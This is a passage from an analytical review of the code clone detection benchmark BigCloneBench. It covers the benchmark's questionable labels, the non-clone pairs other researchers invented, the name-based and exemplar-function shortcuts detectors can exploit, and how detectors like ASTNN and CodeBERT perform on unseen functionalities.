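Some pairs don't meet the partial definition either. The 406 pairs contain 779 different methods, and both auditors judged that 219 (28%) did not have the named functionality even as a minor part. Since each pair has only two members, these 219 methods must appear in at least 110 of the 406 pairs, or 27%. If methods were paired at random across the whole sample, about 48% of pairs would include at least one. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul give the 48% figure only as an illustration, because BigCloneBench pairs methods within a functionality. Two methods that both lack the functionality might also be clones for some other reason.

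Even the 28% depends partly on how "copies a file" is interpreted, because 200 of the 219 methods are from Copy File. The auditors rejected methods that converted the contents while copying, or that read from or wrote to a stream that wasn't a file. The original judges' specification was only "copies a file", so they may have accepted such methods deliberately.

The figures from BigCloneBench's builders also imply a substantial error rate. The builders estimated that at least 15% of the clones were subjective or wrong, based on the 14.5% rate at which judges disagreed about methods. That seems too low, because a pair is in doubt if either of its methods is. If 14.5% of accepted methods are doubtful and pairing is random, both methods are sound in 0.855², or 73%, of pairs, which leaves 27% in doubt. However, a disagreement doesn't mean that the final label is wrong.

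### How many papers relied on these labels?

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that the problem could weaken the claims of 128 of 179 papers. They searched five databases for "BigCloneBench" and found 547 records indexed up to March 20, 2025. After removing duplicates and unsuitable records and adding two papers they already knew of, they had 307 papers. They used GPT-4o to extract information from each paper and suggest a classification. This left 179 papers that used BigCloneBench as a dataset and were not surveys.

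One author then classified the 179 papers with GPT-4o's suggestions in view, and the other without them. GPT-4o had marked 97% of the papers as affected, while the author who saw its suggestions marked 77% and the other marked 70%. They discussed their differences and settled on 128 papers, or 72%. Eleven of the papers they excluded report low recall on WT3/T4, meaning that their detectors found few of the labelled clones and so had evidently not learned to reproduce the labels.

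The claims in the 128 papers might be affected, but the authors stress that inclusion in the count does not mean a particular paper's claims are wrong. Some of the papers also report tests on other datasets, which give their broader conclusions separate support. The authors have not published their classification of individual papers but offer it on request, so readers can't easily check the count.

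### What happens to a published score?

As an illustration, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul take the original ASTNN paper from 2019. It reports a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 88.3% on WT3/T4, for an F1 of 93.7%. They leave the detector's answers unchanged and suppose that only 6.7% of the labelled clones are real, as in their sample. Then

precision = 0.998 × 0.067 ≈ 0.067
recall = 0.883, as before
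F1 = 2 × 0.067 × 0.883 / (0.067 + 0.883) ≈ 0.124

Recall stays the same only if the detector finds real and mislabelled clones at the same rate. Multiplying recall by 0.067 as well would give a recall of 5.9% and an F1 of 6.3%. This would be a mistake, because it divides the real clones the detector found by all the labelled clones, including the 93% that the calculation assumes are not clones.

A calculation not in the paper gives the possible range of ASTNN's corrected F1. It assumes a test set of 1,000 labelled clones, of which 67 are real clones, and 1,000 labelled non-clones, of which none are. ASTNN would classify 883 of the labelled clones and about 2 of the labelled non-clones as clones. The 117 labelled clones it missed could include all 67 of the real ones or none of them, so its corrected F1 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.141.

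ASTNN's F1 of 0.124 is also less bad than it sounds, because so few of the pairs are clones under the corrected labels. A detector that called all 2,000 pairs clones would have an F1 of 0.667 on the original labels but only 0.065 on the corrected ones, about half of ASTNN's score.

A perfect detector for the strict definition, tested on the original labels, would report only the 67 real clones, so it would have perfect precision but a recall of 6.7% and an F1 of 0.126. To get an F1 of 0.9, a detector has to report more than 800 of the 1,000 labelled clones, most of which aren't clones under the strict definition. So if the audit is roughly right, a detector that scores above 0.9 on WT3/T4 can't be applying the strict definition. Older, text-based tools may also be better than their very low recall on WT3/T4 suggests, because many of their supposed misses were probably correct.

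Under the partial definition, ASTNN's score of 93.7% needs a smaller correction, to account for the methods that lack the named functionality. The score would then be evidence that the detector recognises when two methods share a task of the kinds in BigCloneBench, which is a weaker ability than the one of interest in most of these papers.

### Do wrong labels prove overfitting?

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Detectors trained on wrong labels haven't necessarily done this. If the wrong labels were random, no detector could predict them on new pairs, and test scores would be low. ASTNN's high score means that the labels follow some regular pattern that also holds in the test set. The pattern could be shared functionality or something more superficial, and auditing the labels can't establish which.

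We also don't know how the same detectors would perform if researchers trained them on correct labels. The detectors might learn the strict definition well. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul say they did not test any detector on a second dataset and "therefore cannot conclude" that the detectors overfitted. They add that wrong labels could have contributed to the fall in F1 that Kitsios and colleagues found on unseen functionalities.

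### Non-clones that nobody checked

Some researchers have added a second problem by creating their own non-clone labels. BigCloneBench has few labelled non-clones, and machine learning usually needs many examples of both clones and non-clones. An easy way to add more non-clones is to treat any two methods from different functionalities as a non-clone pair.

This works reasonably well for programming contests, where each program solves one set problem and rarely does anything else. BigCloneBench's methods come from real projects and may do several things. Judges accepted 209 methods for more than one functionality. One uploads a file to an FTP server and is on the accepted lists for both "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server". BigCloneBench's rule makes it a clone of a method that connects to an FTP server and only lists the files there. But if a researcher takes the first method from the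 Copy File list and the second from the FTP list, the new rule makes them non-clones.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul traced this practice to the dataset that Yu and colleagues made in 2019 for the TBCCD detector. Yu and colleagues took 9,134 methods from the version with ten functionalities and labelled pairs within a functionality as clones and pairs across functionalities as non-clones. This produced 336,498 clone pairs and 2,080,088 non-clone pairs. The original version has only 258,574 labelled non-clones, so at least 1.8 million of the new ones don't come from BigCloneBench's labels. Wang and colleagues used the same data in 2020 for the FA-AST detector, without explaining where the extra pairs came from.

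For example, the judges decided that method 22442270 implements "Download From Web" but not "Copy File". Its rejection for Copy File justifies six non-clone labels, one for each Copy File exemplar function. But the TBCCD dataset labels the method a non-clone of methods from all nine other functionalities, and nobody had checked whether any of those methods also download something from the web.

CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection of datasets for machine learning on code, includes a modified BigCloneBench with similar faults. It has 1,170,339 non-clone pairs, about four and a half times as many as the original version, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul could not find out how its makers generated the extra ones. Method 22442270 is again paired as a non-clone with methods from every other functionality in the old version, and with some methods from functionalities found only in the newer one. The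 clone pairs also include duplicates, and only 336,090 of the 561,521 are distinct.

Nobody has measured how many of the invented labels are wrong. Under the strict definition most are probably right, since two methods from different functionalities rarely have the same main purpose. But the clone labels in these datasets still follow the partial definition. A detector trained on these datasets therefore learns to treat two methods that share a minor task as clones if they come from the same list, but not necessarily if they come from different lists.

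Kitsios and colleagues left three detectors out of their experiments because other researchers had evaluated them on this kind of data. Other papers still use it. *MAGNET* (2025), which presents a graph-based detector, describes BigCloneBench as having 260,000 non-clone pairs but uses FA-AST's version, for which it lists 947,020. *AST-Enhanced or AST-Overloaded?* (2025) compares graph representations of code on a related version with about 1.3 million non-clone pairs.

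## Can a model score well on BigCloneBench without comparing what code does?

A model can score well on BigCloneBench without comparing what code does. In *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022) built a model whose only input is which words occur in each method. It got an F1 of 0.93 on a common version of BigCloneBench. Three neural detectors, including TBCCD, which Yu had helped create three years earlier, got between 0.93 and 0.96 on the same data.

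The word-only model does well because methods for the same functionality tend to use the same words, and the non-clones in this version pair methods for different functionalities. BigCloneBench's original non-clones have a different weakness instead.

### Why each functionality has its own vocabulary

BigCloneBench's builders found candidate methods mainly by keyword search, so the methods the judges reviewed already shared words. For example, the Copy File search terms `getChannel`, `read` and `write` are all among the 20 most common names in the Copy File methods, according to Yu and colleagues' list.

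The search is only part of the cause, because programmers also often choose similar names for similar jobs. For bubble sort, Svajlenko and colleagues found no suitable keyword, since the algorithm needs no particular library and "sort" matched far too much code. They searched instead for the step that swaps neighbouring elements, `arr[j] = arr[j+1]`, and allowed any names in it. This found 551 methods, of which the judge accepted 163. The accepted methods still have a recognisable vocabulary, including `i`, `j`, `temp`, `tmp` and `swapped`.

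To measure how distinct the vocabularies are, Yu and colleagues took the ten functionalities of the first version and listed the 20 names that occur in the most methods for each. They then compared every two lists using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of names in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The overlap score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The average for BigCloneBench is 0.038, so two lists of 20 typically share one or two names. OJClone is a clone dataset made from the OpenJudge programs, in which students solve set problems in C. Its average is 0.469, or about 13 shared names out of 20, partly because students call their loop variables `i` and `j` whatever the problem is.

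Individual pairs of lists in BigCloneBench differ from the average. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 have no name in common, but Copy File and Decompress Zip share 13. Confusing those two would barely lower a model's score, because the first version of BigCloneBench has only seven accepted methods that decompress an archive.

### Matching topics

Yu and colleagues used the TBCCD dataset, which labels two methods as clones if they come from the same functionality and as non-clones otherwise. A detector can therefore identify the topic of each method separately and answer "clone" if the topics match, without comparing the two pieces of code. For example, if one method contains `MessageDigest` and the other contains `FTPClient`, the first is about hashing and the second is about file transfer, so they aren't clones.

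The detector can misclassify some methods' topics and still score well. Suppose it gets the topic right for 97% of methods and its errors are independent. It will then get both topics right in 0.97², or about 94%, of clone pairs. Topic mistakes cause even fewer errors among non-clone pairs, because a wrong topic matters only if it matches the other method's topic.

Sorting methods into ten known topics is much easier than deciding whether any two methods do the same thing. But a detector that works this way has no topic for code that performs an eleventh task, and it can't tell apart two methods that both copy files but have different purposes.

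It is less clear how well topic matching would work on the version in CodeXGLUE. *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection* (Heinze, 2026) traces this kind of subset to an earlier detector called CDLH and calls the way its non-clones were constructed "quite opaque". Many of these non-clones probably pair methods from different functionalities, and if so, topic matching would help there too.

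### A model that sees only which words occur

Yu and colleagues describe their word-only model, the Linear-Model, as "undesirable-by-design". It parses a method into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code fit together, then discards the tree and keeps only a list of the distinct words in it. Most of these words are names, but a few are labels for kinds of statement, such as "ForStatement".

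The model represents each word w as a list of numbers x_w and multiplies it by a single learned matrix W, which gives 100 numbers per word. It then keeps the largest value in each of the 100 positions:

v_k = the largest value of (x_w W + b)_k over all words w in the method

Every method, long or short, therefore ends up as a list of 100 numbers. The model computes the cosine similarity of two methods' lists, which ranges from −1 to 1, and classifies the pair as a clone if the similarity is above a cutoff. Training adjusts W and b to bring the similarity close to 1 for clones and close to −1 for non-clones.

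The Linear-Model has no information about word order, word frequency or how statements nest, so it may be unable to distinguish a method that copies file `a` to file `b` from one that copies `b` to `a`.

The researchers split the data by method rather than by pair. They set aside 913 methods for testing and used all 416,328 pairs among them, so no test method appeared in a training pair. Both sets covered the same functionalities.

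| Model | F1 on BigCloneBench | F1 on OJClone |
|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| FA-AST | 0.96 | not tested (Java only) |
| Linear-Model | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The paper treats 0.70 as a failure, which is a little harsh, because always answering "clone" would score only 0.125 on this data. Words clearly carry a lot of information on OJClone too, but not nearly enough to match the neural detectors.

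The researchers also tried a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on the two methods joined into one text. It scored 0.75 on BigCloneBench and 0.11 on OJClone, where always answering "clone" would score slightly higher.

OJClone doesn't rule out topic matching either. Its non-clones are solutions to different problems, and the test programs solve the same 15 problems as the training programs. The dataset's makers originally used it to classify programs by the problem they solve. The neural detectors could therefore score 0.98 or 0.99 by recognising the 15 problems, although they would need more than names.

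### What happens when the names are removed?

The Linear-Model can predict most of the labels from words alone, but the neural detectors may not rely on words, since two models can get the same score in different ways. To test whether they do, Yu and colleagues made a second version of the data, AbsBigCloneBench, which hides the names of types, variables and the methods themselves. They kept operators, basic types, member variables and library calls, because a method often can't do its job without those calls. The average Jaccard coefficient between functionalities rose from 0.038 to 0.484, about the same as in OJClone.

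They then trained and tested each model on both versions, in all four combinations. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | ASTNN | TBCCD | FA-AST | Linear-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Names hidden | Names hidden | 0.93 (doubtful) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Original | Names hidden | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Names hidden | Original | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

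ASTNN's reported F1 is doubtful because its precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.82 would give 0.88. The recall may be a misprint for 0.92, which would make the three numbers agree. The Linear-Model's reported F1 of 0.83 is also slightly off, as its precision and recall give 0.84.

Removing the names lowered the scores of detectors trained on the original data by between 0.16 and 0.28, even though the code still did the same things. The same detectors regained almost all of that loss when they were trained on code without the names. The data therefore contained other features that could predict the labels, which the detectors could learn but hadn't learned to rely on while the names were available.

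This is what we would expect from how models learn. Training only rewards a model for making fewer errors on the training pairs. Once the names separate most clones from most non-clones, few errors remain, so there is little pressure to learn anything harder. Yu and colleagues give much the same explanation, that models trained on BigCloneBench converge quickly by using names.

Some of the loss could have occurred because code with hidden names looks unlike anything in the original training data, which might confuse even a detector that had learned plenty about structure. The detectors also did much better than a model that always answers "clone", which would get an F1 of 0.24 because about 13.7% of the pairs in this data are clones. The detectors seem to have depended heavily, but not completely, on names.

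Yu and colleagues take the recovery after retraining as evidence that the detectors can learn "semantic features" such as structure. This is less convincing, because many of the words that identify a functionality are library calls, and AbsBigCloneBench keeps those. `getChannel` still suggests copying a file, and `executeUpdate` a database. The Jaccard coefficient could have risen because generic names that occur everywhere filled the top-20 lists, even though the revealing calls remained in the code. The Linear-Model still gets 0.83, so there must be plenty of clues left. The non-clones also still come from different functionalities, so topic matching remains a good strategy. The retrained detectors may have learned to recognise the ten topics from library calls and structure instead of from all the names.

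### A second shortcut: look for the exemplar functions

Topic matching should work badly on BigCloneBench's original non-clones, because the two methods in each pair relate to the same functionality and are likely to share words.

In these pairs, the giveaway is instead the presence of an exemplar function. Under the builders' pairing rules, every labelled non-clone contains one, but hardly any labelled clones do. This suggests a simple rule of answering "clone" unless one of the two methods is an exemplar function.

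The scores below are not results from the literature. They come from applying this rule to the published counts. With s exemplar functions and p accepted methods, the rule finds every clone pair that consists of two accepted methods and misses the rest, so

recall = p(p − 1) / ((s + p)(s + p − 1))

Its precision is 100%, because it never classifies a labelled non-clone as a clone. For Copy File, s is 6 and p is 3,084. It misses the clones that contain an exemplar function, which are 6 × 3,084 + 15 = 18,519 of the 4,772,505 clones, so its recall is 99.6%. The other counts in the table are also from the first version of the dataset.

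| Functionality | Exemplar functions | Accepted methods | Labelled clones | Clones with an exemplar function | Recall of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy File | 6 | 3,084 | 4,772,505 | 18,519 | 99.6% |
| Secure Hash | 1 | 1,342 | 901,153 | 1,342 | 99.9% |
| Web Download | 3 | 910 | 416,328 | 2,733 | 99.3% |
| Bubble Sort | 14 | 163 | 15,576 | 2,373 | 84.8% |

The rule does best on the largest functionalities, which also contain most of the pairs. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul counted 8,584,153 labelled clones in the downloadable release with 43 functionalities, of which 42,381 contain an exemplar function. The rule's recall is therefore 99.5% and its F1 is 0.998.

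Answering "clone" every time already gives an F1 of 0.984 on this data, so the exemplar rule's 0.998 is not impressive by itself. But the rule gets all 279,032 non-clones right, while always answering "clone" gets all of them wrong. The difference is much clearer on a balanced sample, where the rule still has an F1 of about 0.998 and always answering "clone" has 0.667.

Kitsios and colleagues report that the developers of several detectors, including ASTNN, drew balanced samples of 20,000 clones and 20,000 non-clones from the version of BigCloneBench with 43 functionalities. If all the non-clones were labelled ones, only about 99 of the 20,000 clones would contain an exemplar function, so the rule would make about 99 mistakes in 40,000 pairs.

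A detector could plausibly learn something like this. The dataset has only about 100 exemplar functions, so each would appear in 200 of the 20,000 non-clone pairs on average. A random split of the pairs would therefore put the same exemplars in both the training and test sets. The exemplars also tend to be short and do only one thing, so a detector might recognise them by their style.

None of this shows that trained detectors use the rule. ASTNN's published precision of 99.8% on WT3/T4 is consistent with using the rule, but its recall of 88.3% is too low, since the rule alone would find more than 99% of those clones. One could test this by giving a trained detector pairs of unrelated methods, none of them exemplar functions. If it relied on the rule, it would classify nearly all the pairs as clones.

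The shortcut would be awkward to remove. Leaving out every pair with an exemplar function would also leave out every labelled non-clone. Researchers could keep only the clone pairs that contain an exemplar function, so that its presence no longer distinguished clones from non-clones, but which exemplar function a pair contained would still hint at its label. In the first version of the benchmark, the judges accepted 8% of the candidates for Copy File and 92% of those for a database functionality called "SQL Update and Rollback", so a detector could do well by guessing "non-clone" for the Copy File pairs and "clone" for the database pairs.

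### Are names a fair clue?

Names are useful evidence of what code does, so a detector has good reason to use them. A method that calls `MessageDigest` and `digest` very probably computes a hash, and a programmer reading it would use the same clue. Yu and colleagues accept that clones in real projects may well have similar names, and that hiding the names could make the task harder than it is in practice. They reply that clones can also have different names, and a benchmark with very few such clones can't be used to check whether a detector would find them.

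The reply seems right for a dataset that claims to test semantic clones, which are supposed to be pairs that do the same thing in different ways. It matters less for someone searching ordinary, well-named code for a familiar task. It matters more when names are little help, as with malware whose author has disguised them, or when two programmers use different libraries for the same job.

Yu and colleagues go further and argue that detectors that do well on AbsBigCloneBench will also work in real projects. Their evidence is that detectors trained with hidden names do well on the original BigCloneBench, whose code comes from real projects. But most of the benchmark's methods came from a keyword search, and its training and test sets cover the same ten functionalities. The code in an ordinary project isn't selected by keyword or limited to functionalities the detector saw in training.

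The disputed labels don't affect the finding that words alone are enough to reproduce the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. They also don't affect the drop when names are hidden, because hiding a name changes neither what the code does nor its label. But they are another reason to doubt that the retrained detectors had learned what the code does.

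## How do clone detectors perform on kinds of code they were not trained on?

Clone detectors do much worse on functionalities that were missing from their training data, and several do no better than chance. Kitsios and colleagues trained three detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on pairs of answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Half of the pairs were clones, and the detectors' accuracy was between 49% and 51%. Their F1 scores were 0.64 to 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 they would have scored by always answering "clone".

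In real use, a clone detector will mostly be run on code with functionalities it wasn't trained on. Training datasets cover between 10 and 104 functionalities, and Kitsios and colleagues argue that a large project contains far more. One use they found in the literature is keeping duplicates out of a project by checking new code before it is added. A detector that recognises only file copying and a few dozen other tasks would be little help with this.

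### What each kind of split lets through

The simplest way to divide a clone dataset is to shuffle the labelled pairs and put some in the training set and the rest in the test set. The same method can then appear in both sets, in different pairs. The evaluations of ASTNN and CodeGrid (a detector that lays code out on a grid, like an image) used samples of 20,000 clones and 20,000 non-clones. If 54% of the clones came from Copy File, as in the full dataset, only about 3,090 methods would make up 10,800 pairs, and each method would appear in about seven pairs on average. With four fifths of the pairs in the training set, nearly every Copy File method in the test set would be in the training set too.

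A detector could then classify test pairs correctly by memorising training pairs. If A and B are a clone pair in the training data, and so are B and C, then A and C must also be a clone pair, because BigCloneBench labels every pair within a group as clones.

Splitting by snippet, which means dividing the methods into two sets before forming pairs within each set, prevents this. CodeXGLUE's version of BigCloneBench seems to have been split this way, since its test set has 415,416 pairs, exactly the number that 912 methods can form (912 × 911 / 2), and 912 is a tenth of the methods in the dataset. But the same functionalities are in both sets, so a detector can still succeed by recognising the topic of each method. Scores on this kind of test are now close to the maximum. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an accuracy of 99.0% for ModernBERT on 415,416 BigCloneBench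 pairs.

The third option is to split by functionality, so that all the code for copying files, for instance, is in either the training set or the test set. Liu, Lin and colleagues argued for this split in *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities?* (2021). They say the usual practice was to split by snippet, whereas Kitsios and colleagues describe random splits of the pairs. Both groups say the usual test sets contained only functionalities from the training data. TBCCD was an early exception, because its developers had also tried a split by functionality.

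Even with this split, the functionalities in the training and test sets can be related, as Copy File and Copy Directory are, and a detector can still exploit any quirk found throughout the dataset.

### Training on some programming problems and testing on others

Liu and colleagues used OJClone, which has 500 student solutions to each of 104 problems. They divided the problems into seven groups of 14 or 15, trained a detector on each group, and tested each detector on all seven. Seven of the 49 tests used new pairs of solutions to the problems the detector was trained on, and the other 42 used only new problems.

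| Detector | Average F1, same problems | Average F1, new problems |
|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| TBCCD | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Always "clone" | 0.125 | 0.125 |

ASTNN's scores on new problems ranged from 0.25 to 0.61. Liu and colleagues conclude that the detectors had probably learned to classify programs by the problem they solve rather than to compare them.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because only 1 pair in 15 was a clone and the detectors did far better than always answering "clone". Suppose a detector's precision and recall are both 0.42. Out of 1,500 pairs, it finds 42 of the 100 clones and wrongly reports 58 of the 1,400 non-clones (about 4%) as clones. On a balanced test set, it would be 69% accurate. Its F1 there would be 0.575, below the 0.64 to 0.66 of the detectors that did no better than chance on the Stack Overflow pairs. An F1 of 0.42 on one dataset can therefore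 reflect more ability than an F1 of 0.66 on another.

The scores on new problems may be slightly too high, though, because Liu and colleagues validated the detectors on labelled pairs from the same group they then tested on.

Training on a wider variety of problems improved the results. Liu and colleagues drew 30,000 training pairs from increasing numbers of problems. As the number rose from 15 to 89, average F1 on problems not used in training rose from 0.44 to 0.61 for ASTNN and from 0.48 to 0.63 for TBCCD. About four fifths of ASTNN's gain came from the first 30 added problems, so adding more would probably not have closed the gap.

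Unfamiliar words caused part of the loss. ASTNN's vocabulary consists of the 3,000 most common words in its training code, and it replaces all others with the same placeholder, which affected 13.7% of the words in the new problems. When Liu and colleagues kept only the test programs with the fewest unknown words, lowering the share to 9.4%, ASTNN's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51. TBCCD avoids the placeholder by building each word from its letters. When it used an ordinary vocabulary instead, its F1 on new problems fell from 0.48 to 0.31. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that these detectors depend heavily on names.

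A detector can also improve on a new kind of code if someone labels examples of it for training. In one simulation, ASTNN needed about 3,600 labelled pairs from a new group, selected because it was least sure about them, to match its score after training on 30,000 pairs from that group. This reduced the labelling by 88%, but each new kind of code still needs thousands of labelled pairs.

### Unseen functionalities in BigCloneBench

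Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, tested CodeBERT, a larger model pre-trained on a big collection of code and documentation. After they trained it to detect clones on CodeXGLUE's version of BigCloneBench, its F1 was 0.944 on that version's test set. They then tested it on the version with 43 functionalities. Its F1 was 0.683 when they removed every pair containing a method seen in training, and 0.490 when they also removed the functionalities seen in training.

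If CodeXGLUE splits by snippet, the methods in its test set were already unfamiliar, so something other than unfamiliar methods must explain the first drop. Possible causes include the larger version's additional functionalities and different non-clones. The second drop seems to reflect unfamiliar functionalities.

These scores are also hard to interpret because about 97% of the labelled pairs in the larger version are clones. Always answering "clone" would therefore give an F1 of about 0.98. CodeBERT's precision was 98% in both tests, roughly what picking pairs at random would give. Its recall was 52% in the first test and 33% in the second, so most of the fall in F1 came from CodeBERT answering "clone" less often. One can't tell from these scores whether it was still distinguishing clones from non-clones.

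Two other experiments used balanced test sets, which are easier to interpret. In *A Neural Network Architecture for Program Understanding Inspired by Human Behaviors*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) noticed that every functionality in CodeXGLUE's test set was also in its training set. They made a new version, BCB-F, with 22 functionalities for training, 11 for validation and 10 for testing. Pinku and colleagues trained detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on SemanticCloneBench, the dataset of Stack Overflow answers. In that dataset, two answers to the same question count as clones, and answers to different questions count as non-clones.

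Both papers give precision (p) and recall (r), from which one can calculate accuracy on a balanced test set:

accuracy = (1 + r − r(1 − p)/p) / 2

The term r(1 − p)/p is the share of non-clones that the detector wrongly reports.

| Test | Detector | F1 on BigCloneBench | F1 on the new test | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCB-F | ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.67 | 50% |
| BCB-F | FA-AST | 0.95 | 0.67 | 50% |
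| BCB-F | PLBART | 0.972 | 0.681 | 53% |
| BCB-F | CodeBERT | 0.965 | 0.708 | 65% |
| BCB-F | PGNN-EK | 0.974 | 0.724 | 67% |
| SemanticCloneBench | ASTNN | 0.937 | 0.489 | 59% |
| SemanticCloneBench | GMN | 0.949 | 0.680 | 57% |
| SemanticCloneBench | CodeBERT | 0.936 | 0.559 | 63% |
| Either | Always "clone" | not applicable | 0.67 | 50% |

On BCB-F, ASTNN and FA-AST classified every pair as a clone. The other three detectors all use models pretrained on large amounts of code. PGNN-EK, which Zhu and colleagues designed, did best but still got a third of the pairs wrong. The split isn't completely clean, since Zhu and colleagues list "Load Custom Font" in both the training and test sets.

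In the other experiment, the detector with the highest F1 on SemanticCloneBench had the lowest accuracy of the three. Pinku and colleagues recommend this detector, GMN, partly because of its F1 of 0.680. GMN is graph-based and closely related to FA-AST. It labelled 92% of the clones as clones, but it also labelled 78% of the non-clones as clones. CodeBERT was better at telling clones from non-clones, although its F1 was 0.12 lower.

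### A balanced test with 23 functionalities

Kitsios and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments. They first rebalanced BigCloneBench, because three functionalities made up 90% of the 40,000-pair sample that earlier researchers had used. Their new version has 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 functionalities, or 4,600 pairs in total. They left out the other 20 functionalities, which had too few pairs.

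When first trained and tested on a random split of the rebalanced dataset, the detectors still had F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.978. The rebalancing could have made the dataset harder under any split, because it left it smaller and more varied, but these high scores show that it doesn't explain the much lower scores in the other tests.

They ran three such tests. In the first, they trained a detector on all but one of the 23 functionalities and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each functionality. In the second, they trained on all 23 and tested on SemanticCloneBench. In the third, they swapped the training and test datasets. Each cell of the table gives F1 followed by accuracy.

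| Detector | F1, random split | One functionality left out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.940 | 0.855 (82%) | 0.657 (50%) | 0.632 (51%) |
| ASTNN | 0.978 | 0.773 (71%) | 0.652 (49%) | 0.427 (51%) |
| CodeGrid | 0.925 | 0.667 (56%) | 0.638 (51%) | 0.498, doubtful (52%) |
| Always "clone" | 0.667 | 0.667 (50%) | 0.667 (50%) | 0.667 (50%) |

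CodeGrid's last F1 is doubtful because its precision and recall give 0.423.

Kitsios and colleagues summarise these results as an average drop in F1 of 31%. They measure all nine drops in percentage points from the scores in the detectors' original papers. They give the largest drop as 48%, but ASTNN's F1 fell by 51 points, from 0.938 to 0.427.

All three detectors were at or very near chance in both tests across datasets, so the average drop of 31% does not mean that they kept about two thirds of their ability. On balanced data, a detector that starts with an F1 of 0.95 and loses all ability to tell clones from non-clones, answering "clone" every time, drops only 28 points. The average also includes the first test, where CodeBERT and ASTNN kept a good part of their ability.

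### Why do the scores fall?

A new dataset differs from the old one in more than its functionalities. According to Pinku and colleagues, snippets average 33 lines in their version of BigCloneBench and 17 in SemanticCloneBench. Kitsios and colleagues reply that both datasets contain code by many authors on many subjects, so a detector shouldn't have overfitted to one coding style. That is only partly convincing, because code from thousands of projects can still look different from short forum answers.

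Their stronger argument is that F1 also fell when they left out one functionality within BigCloneBench. But the fall was much smaller there, with CodeBERT's accuracy still at 82%, compared with 50% on SemanticCloneBench. If unseen functionalities were the whole problem, the two results would probably be closer.

The exemplar-function shortcut may explain some of the difference. A detector that labels a pair a clone unless it detects an exemplar function could still do well on a BigCloneBench functionality missing from its training data, because the non-clones there also contain exemplar functions. Stack Overflow answers contain no exemplar functions, so the detector would label nearly every pair a clone.

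The results on SemanticCloneBench look much like that:

| Detector | Clones labelled "clone" | Non-clones labelled "clone" |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 96% | 96% |
| ASTNN | 96% | 99% |
| CodeGrid | 86% | 84% |

These shares come from the published precision and recall. CodeBERT's two figures match its accuracy only if they are swapped, so the table is based on the assumption that they were printed in the wrong order.

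Pinku and colleagues used a version of BigCloneBench with over a million non-clones, most of which can't be the original non-clones with exemplar functions. Their ASTNN labelled only 39% of the clones and 20% of the non-clones in SemanticCloneBench as clones. This fits the explanation but is circumstantial evidence, because the two experiments differ in other ways. A direct test would replace the exemplar functions in the training data with ordinary methods and check whether the detectors still labelled almost everything as a clone.

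BigCloneBench's partial definition of a clone is another possible cause. A detector trained on it may learn that sharing one small task is enough, and then report too many clones elsewhere. This could explain some errors on borderline pairs, but it can't easily explain why ASTNN labelled 99% of the non-clone pairs as clones. Answers to two different questions usually share no task, so most of these pairs aren't clones under the partial definition either.

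To reduce their dependence on that definition, Kitsios and colleagues repeated the experiments with OpenJudge, a dataset in which each program solves an assigned problem. ASTNN's accuracy on SemanticCloneBench was 66% after training on OpenJudge, compared with 49% after training on BigCloneBench. Its F1 was lower, at 0.595 instead of 0.652, so F1 alone would have favoured the worse training set. CodeBERT's accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, while CodeGrid labelled every pair a clone.

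OpenJudge's stricter definition of a clone may have helped. Its non-clones may also have helped, because they pair solutions to different problems, and SemanticCloneBench's non-clones similarly pair answers to different questions.

### Can different training help?

Kitsios and colleagues also trained all three detectors with contrastive learning, the method that draws the representations of clones together and pushes those of non-clones apart. Let d be the distance between the two snippets' lists of numbers, and let y be 1 for clones and 0 for non-clones. Training stops pushing non-clones apart once d reaches a set margin m, so the penalty for each pair is proportional to

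y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − d)²

After training, the detector classifies a pair as clones if the cosine similarity of the two lists is at least 0.5. The table again gives F1 and accuracy.

| Detector with contrastive learning | One functionality left out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.857 (83%) | 0.841 (85%) | 0.676 (67%) |
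| ASTNN | 0.736 (71%) | 0.707 (62%) | 0.683 (58%) |
| CodeGrid | 0.756 (70%) | 0.644 (51%) | 0.672 (64%) |

The paper reports an average F1 gain of 9 points and a maximum of 26. ASTNN had the largest gain, in the last column, but its accuracy there rose only from 51% to 58%. The most impressive result is CodeBERT's on SemanticCloneBench. Its F1 gain was smaller, at 18 points, but its accuracy rose from 50% to 85%, taking it from useless to fairly good on this dataset.

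CodeBERT's recovery also shows that its training data contained enough information to do much better on SemanticCloneBench, so having seen too few functionalities doesn't fully explain the original failure. Contrastive learning may not account for all of the improvement, because the new version also processes the two snippets separately, whereas the ordinary CodeBERT reads them together. Kitsios and colleagues also tried six combinations of settings for the contrastive versions but left the settings of the ordinary detectors unchanged.

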